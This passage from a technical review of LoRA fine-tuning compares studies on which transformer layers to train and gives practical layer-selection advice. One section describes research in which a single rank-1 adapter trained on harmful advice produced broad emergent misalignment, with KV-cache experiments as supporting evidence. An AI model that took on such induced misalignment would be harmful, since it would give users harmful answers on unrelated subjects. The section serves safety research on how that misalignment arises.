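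The 7B difference of 0.095 is large enough to take seriously. If the scores come from all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, sampling error alone would give a difference between two models a standard error of about 0.018. The gains of 0.03 in the 13B and 32B models are less than twice that. They also come from comparing the best of several configurations with a single baseline, which tends to overstate the gains.

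Two other details make the scores harder to interpret. The 7B model's best score is higher than those of the 13B and 32B models, although larger models normally do better at mathematics. Something other than mathematical ability, such as the answer format or the learning rate, may have affected the results. The paper also describes the number of trainable parameters as nearly constant, but says that the best 32B configuration used fewer than the baseline.

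Zhao and colleagues also divided the 13B model more finely, training one tenth of the layers at a time on ToxiGen, a dataset about hateful language. This gave a smoother pattern. Accuracy rose from 0.450 for the first tenth to 0.477 for the fifth, then fell to 0.382 for the last, so training the layers nearest the loss again gave the worst result.

The study also measured how well the 13B model kept its earlier abilities, using perplexity on two sets of text. On the first set, perplexity was 14.53 before training, 14.54 after training only the third and fourth fifths of the layers, and 14.70 after training all layers. The last two figures differ by about 1%, and a model that learns less usually forgets less. The comparison would be more informative with the GSM8K score for the same configuration.

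Zhao and colleagues conclude that new knowledge may reside mainly in the middle layers. Their layer swaps can't confirm this, because the swaps barely changed the scores. Training the middle layers doesn't always work best, either. In the DiaBlo experiment on Llama3-8B described earlier, training only the first quarter of the layers gave the best results on school mathematics.

### How the best depth varies with the task

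Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, compared five kinds of learning in Llama-3.1-8B: new words for existing concepts, new facts, rules about when to respond in a certain way, invented causal laws, and procedures with required steps. For each kind, they wrote 25 separate items to learn, then placed LoRA matrices in an early, middle or late quarter of the layers, or in all of them.

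They separately scored whether the model learned the item (acquisition), whether it used the item correctly in new situations (transfer), and whether it avoided using it where the item did not apply (boundedness).

| What the model learned | Best of the early, middle and late layers |
|---|---|
| New words | Early for acquisition and boundedness |
| Facts | Late |
| Response rules | Late for the response itself, middle for knowing when to use it |
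| Causal laws | Middle |
| Procedures | Middle for transfer, late for boundedness |

For new words, training only the early layers gave 97.2% acquisition, almost as high as the 99.7% from training all layers and 20.9 percentage points higher than training only the late layers. Boundedness was also much better, at 68.0% compared with 39.7%. But transfer was 44.3 points lower than with all layers trained, so boundedness may have improved partly because the model uses the new word less in any unfamiliar sentence, whether or not the word belongs there.

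The main runs used the same LoRA rank in every trained layer, which gave the all-layer version four times as many trainable weights. Ramnauth and Scassellati repeated the runs with equal numbers of trainable weights, and the main patterns largely remained. Most of the planned comparisons also came out the same way in five model families. A layer's distance from the loss is the same for all five kinds of learning, so it cannot explain why early layers suited one kind and late layers another.

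The quarters were samples from different depths and did not cover the whole model, so the best layers for a task could lie between them. The best layers also depend on the method. Ramnauth and Scassellati's LoRA training worked better in late layers, but earlier work they cite edited individual facts by changing feed-forward weights in the middle layers, so a model can apparently acquire a fact at more than one depth.

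*Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) found a similar mixture by intervening on model components after LoRA training. Some early layers were important for every task, while the important middle and late layers varied by task. The paper suggests that early changes matter across tasks because more of the network comes after them.

### What one small adapter can do

Training only a single layer makes the dependence on the rest of the network easier to see. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) did this in the looped model Ouro-1.4B. The paper measures "reach" in lines, and the frozen model reached 2.5 lines after four loops.

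A LoRA at layer 6 that was active only in the last loop raised reach to 21.6 lines. The same kind of LoRA at layer 20 gave a reach of 2.6 lines, almost no improvement, even though it had learned the answer format. When the layer-20 LoRA was active in every loop, its reach was at least 24 lines after four loops.

This is because the model does the necessary work in its middle layers. In the last loop, layer 20 comes after them, so a LoRA there cannot affect that work. In an earlier loop, layer 20's output passes through the middle layers in the next loop. The same pattern held in a larger version of the model. A last-loop LoRA at layer 24 still had 24 layers after it but gained much less than one at layer 12, so having more layers after the adapter was not enough if they were not the ones that do this work.

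A 2025 paper by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, applied the same idea to a behaviour of more concern for safety. They trained a single rank-1 adapter in a middle layer on narrowly harmful advice, and the model became misaligned on unrelated questions. A rank-1 adapter changes a layer's output from $Wx$ to

$$Wx + b\,(a^{\top}x),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are vectors. Whatever the input, the adapter can only add more or less of one fixed vector, $b$.

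The vector adds so little computation that it can hardly contain everything involved in giving harmful answers on many subjects. It more likely triggers abilities that the frozen layers already had. This agrees with the KV-cache experiments in the previous section, where an unchanged model gave misaligned answers once it received a fine-tuned model's cached activations.

The result shows that changing one middle layer is enough to produce emergent misalignment, so the change need not be close to the output. It does not show that the layer is necessary, or that full fine-tuning on the same data would concentrate the change there. Training the adapter at each layer in turn would show how many layers can produce the same effect. Restoring that layer's base weights in a fully fine-tuned model would show whether the misalignment from full fine-tuning depends on changes to that layer.

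### Choosing layers by their gradients

Training the layers with the largest gradients would work best if gradient size showed where learning should happen. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that raw gradients are a poor guide to which layers to train, because they depend on the size of a layer's activations.

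Suppose an adapter has one weight $\theta$, receives an activation $\phi$, and should output a correction $r$. With squared loss, its gradient at $\theta = 0$ has size $|\mathbb{E}[\phi r]|$, and the largest possible reduction in loss is

$$\frac{\left(\mathbb{E}[\phi r]\right)^2}{2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi^2]} .$$

If the activation becomes ten times larger, so does the gradient, but the possible reduction in loss stays the same because a weight one tenth the size gives the same correction. Xu and colleagues therefore divide each layer's average gradient norm by the root-mean-square length of its activations.

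In GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, this score fell steadily from input to output. The researchers trained LoRA in four layers at a time on three tasks that turn structured data into sentences, giving six comparisons across the two models. The four lowest-scoring layers, near the output, did worst in all six. Four random layers beat the four highest-scoring layers, near the input, in five of the six. Layers with middling scores did best in four comparisons, and layers spread evenly through the network did best in two.

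Xu and colleagues attribute the weak results from the early layers to their activations, which vary along only a few directions. A layer may have a large error to correct and still be difficult to train. The gradient at the start of training measures the slope of the loss but doesn't show how easily training can follow that slope.

In larger models, the best choice varied more. With Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, training five high-scoring early layers gave 75.8%, compared with 61.3% for five layers near the output and 70.4% for all layers. Those early layers had the smallest raw gradients, so choosing by raw gradient size would have excluded the best group. Yet across two models and four datasets, training all layers did better in seven of the eight comparisons. All runs used the same rank per layer, so the all-layer runs had several times as many trainable weights.

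The same paper explains why scores for separate layers do not simply add up. Near the starting point, the most that a group of layers can lower the loss is approximately

$$\Delta(S) = \tfrac12\, g_S^{\top} H_{SS}^{-1} g_S ,$$

where $g_S$ is the group's gradient and $H_{SS}$ is its matrix of second derivatives, which includes the interactions between layers. Take two layers with one weight each, gradients of 1, second derivatives of 1 and an interaction of 0.5. Either layer alone can lower the loss by 0.5, but both together lower it by only 0.67. Freezing one of them therefore costs just 0.17, although it could have achieved 0.5 alone. Selective training measures the larger number, and it can make a layer look important when the others could largely replace it.

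Selecting individual weights has worked better than selecting layers, at least in reinforcement learning. Sehanobish and Lovering found that training only the LoRA entries with the largest average gradients could match full LoRA, while training random entries achieved almost nothing. This also held in Qwen2.5-7B, whose accuracy on the competition problems in MATH-500 rose from 53.6% to 55.2% with random entries and to 74.8% with selected ones. Training the random entries changed the weights by a similar total amount but barely changed the model's predictions.

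The choice of entries mattered much less in models that had already learned to follow instructions. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training random entries raised the MATH-500 score from 43.6% to 50.2%, and training selected entries raised it to 50.8%.

Supervised training on reasoning examples gave a less stable result. With 5,000 trainable entries chosen at random, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 41.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It scored 43.3% with entries chosen by the size of their average gradient, but only 31.1% with entries chosen by their average squared gradient, about the same as before training. The paper's text describes a ten-point advantage over random selection, but its table does not support this. The difference between 41.1% and 43.3% is only about four of the test's 198 questions.

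### Choosing layers by how much they change

Billa tested the related idea of training only the layers whose activations had changed most in ordinary fine-tuning. Billa compared these layers with an equal number of randomly chosen layers and with LoRA in every layer, adjusting the rank so that the total number of trainable weights was the same in each case. The table shows the final loss after 2,000 steps, averaged over two runs.

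| Model and objective | Most-changed layers | Random layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, masked words | 2.440 | 2.305 | 2.257 |
| BERT, next sentence | 0.694 | 0.690 | 0.689 |
| BERT, SimCSE | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Mamba, next token | 1.178 | 1.180 | 1.148 |
| Mamba, SimCSE | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Mamba, Barlow Twins | 96.55 | 97.73 | 94.39 |

In Mamba, training only the most-changed layers worked better than training random ones in five of six individual comparisons, though the difference was tiny for next-token prediction. In BERT, training random layers worked better on two of the three objectives. Billa suggests that targeting the most-changed layers helps more when change is concentrated in a few layers, as it is in Mamba. Training every layer at a lower rank usually worked better than either approach.

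In a second experiment, Billa unfroze layers one group at a time, starting from the output, until the final loss came within 5% of the loss from full fine-tuning. For next-token prediction, Mamba needed only the last two of its 24 layers. BERT needed the last six of its 12 to predict masked words, and both models needed every layer for SimCSE. Because Billa always started from the output, these results do not show whether the same number of early or middle layers would have worked as well.

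Another method is to find where activations change quickly from one layer to the next before any fine-tuning. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) measured how similar each layer's activations were to those of its neighbours. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the largest shifts were between layers 8 and 14.

They then fine-tuned the model and restored the original weights in small groups of neighbouring layers. This raised the loss most around the layers where the activations had shifted most. Across five datasets, the rank correlation between a layer's similarity to its neighbours and the rise in loss was between −0.84 and −0.88. The relationship was weak in the base version of LLaMA-2-7B, so it may hold only for models that have already had some fine-tuning.

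The study is unusual because it tested the same layers in both ways. When Liu and colleagues trained only the five layers with the largest shifts, test loss fell faster than when they trained the five with the smallest, and almost as fast as when they trained the whole model. So the layers that an ordinary run relied on were also good layers to train. The comparison covers only the first 50 training steps on two datasets. It also doesn't include randomly chosen groups of layers, so it is unclear whether the layers with the largest shifts were especially good to train or those with the smallest were especially bad.

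*From Behavior to Geometry* (2026) also used an analysis of ordinary LoRA training to decide where to train. In a task about choosing the right meaning of an ambiguous word, the new directions LoRA learned were in the middle layers. Concentrating LoRA there improved results without a larger training budget. But this version also varied the rank and adjusted how the model scored its answers, so the gain may not come from the location alone.

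### Choosing layers in practice

Training all layers is normally the best starting point for a developer with enough memory. It was the best option in most of the comparisons by Billa and by Xu and colleagues, with the OLMo 2 results as the main exception. Training only late layers saves time and memory because backpropagation can stop at the lowest trainable layer. In GPT-2 Medium, training four layers near the output took 30–34% less time and used 56% less memory than training four near the input. These savings can justify training only late layers even if they learn somewhat less.

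Gradients are most useful for making a shortlist of locations to test. They are quick to measure: Sehanobish and Lovering needed about 50 passes through the model and less than ten seconds. The evidence supports averaging the gradients over many examples before taking their size, and correcting for the size of the activations when comparing layers. It also suggests that making a shortlist is most worthwhile in reinforcement learning on a base model, where training poorly chosen weights can prevent learning altogether.

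*What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) warns that methods for choosing layers measure different things. Disabling a layer shows how much the model already depends on it, while the size of its LoRA update shows how much training changed it. A layer can score highly on one measure but not the other, and neither directly measures how well the layer would learn if it were the only one trained.

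Any shortlist therefore needs testing against simple alternatives:

- Several random groups with the same number of layers and trainable weights. In supervised fine-tuning, almost any group may work, and a selection method can then look successful without having identified anything.
- Layers spread evenly through the network. In GPT-2, this was never far behind the best group.
- All layers, once at the same rank and once at a lower rank that equalises the number of trainable weights. Raschka, in *where to insert lora adapters*, similarly recommends keeping the counts close when the aim is to compare locations.

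Each group of layers should have its own learning rate, because a rate chosen for training all layers may be wrong for a small group. The developer should choose the best group on validation data and report its score on separate test data. If ten groups were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 1.2 percentage points, the highest-scoring group would appear almost two points better than average.

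Training loss alone is not enough to compare the layer groups, since the late adapter in the looped model learned only the answer format. Testing in new situations, and in cases where the behaviour should not appear, can reveal differences that are not visible in the loss. If the aim is to find which layers hold a behaviour after ordinary fine-tuning, the groups that learn it well are only candidates. The next step is to swap those layers between the base model and a fully fine-tuned one.
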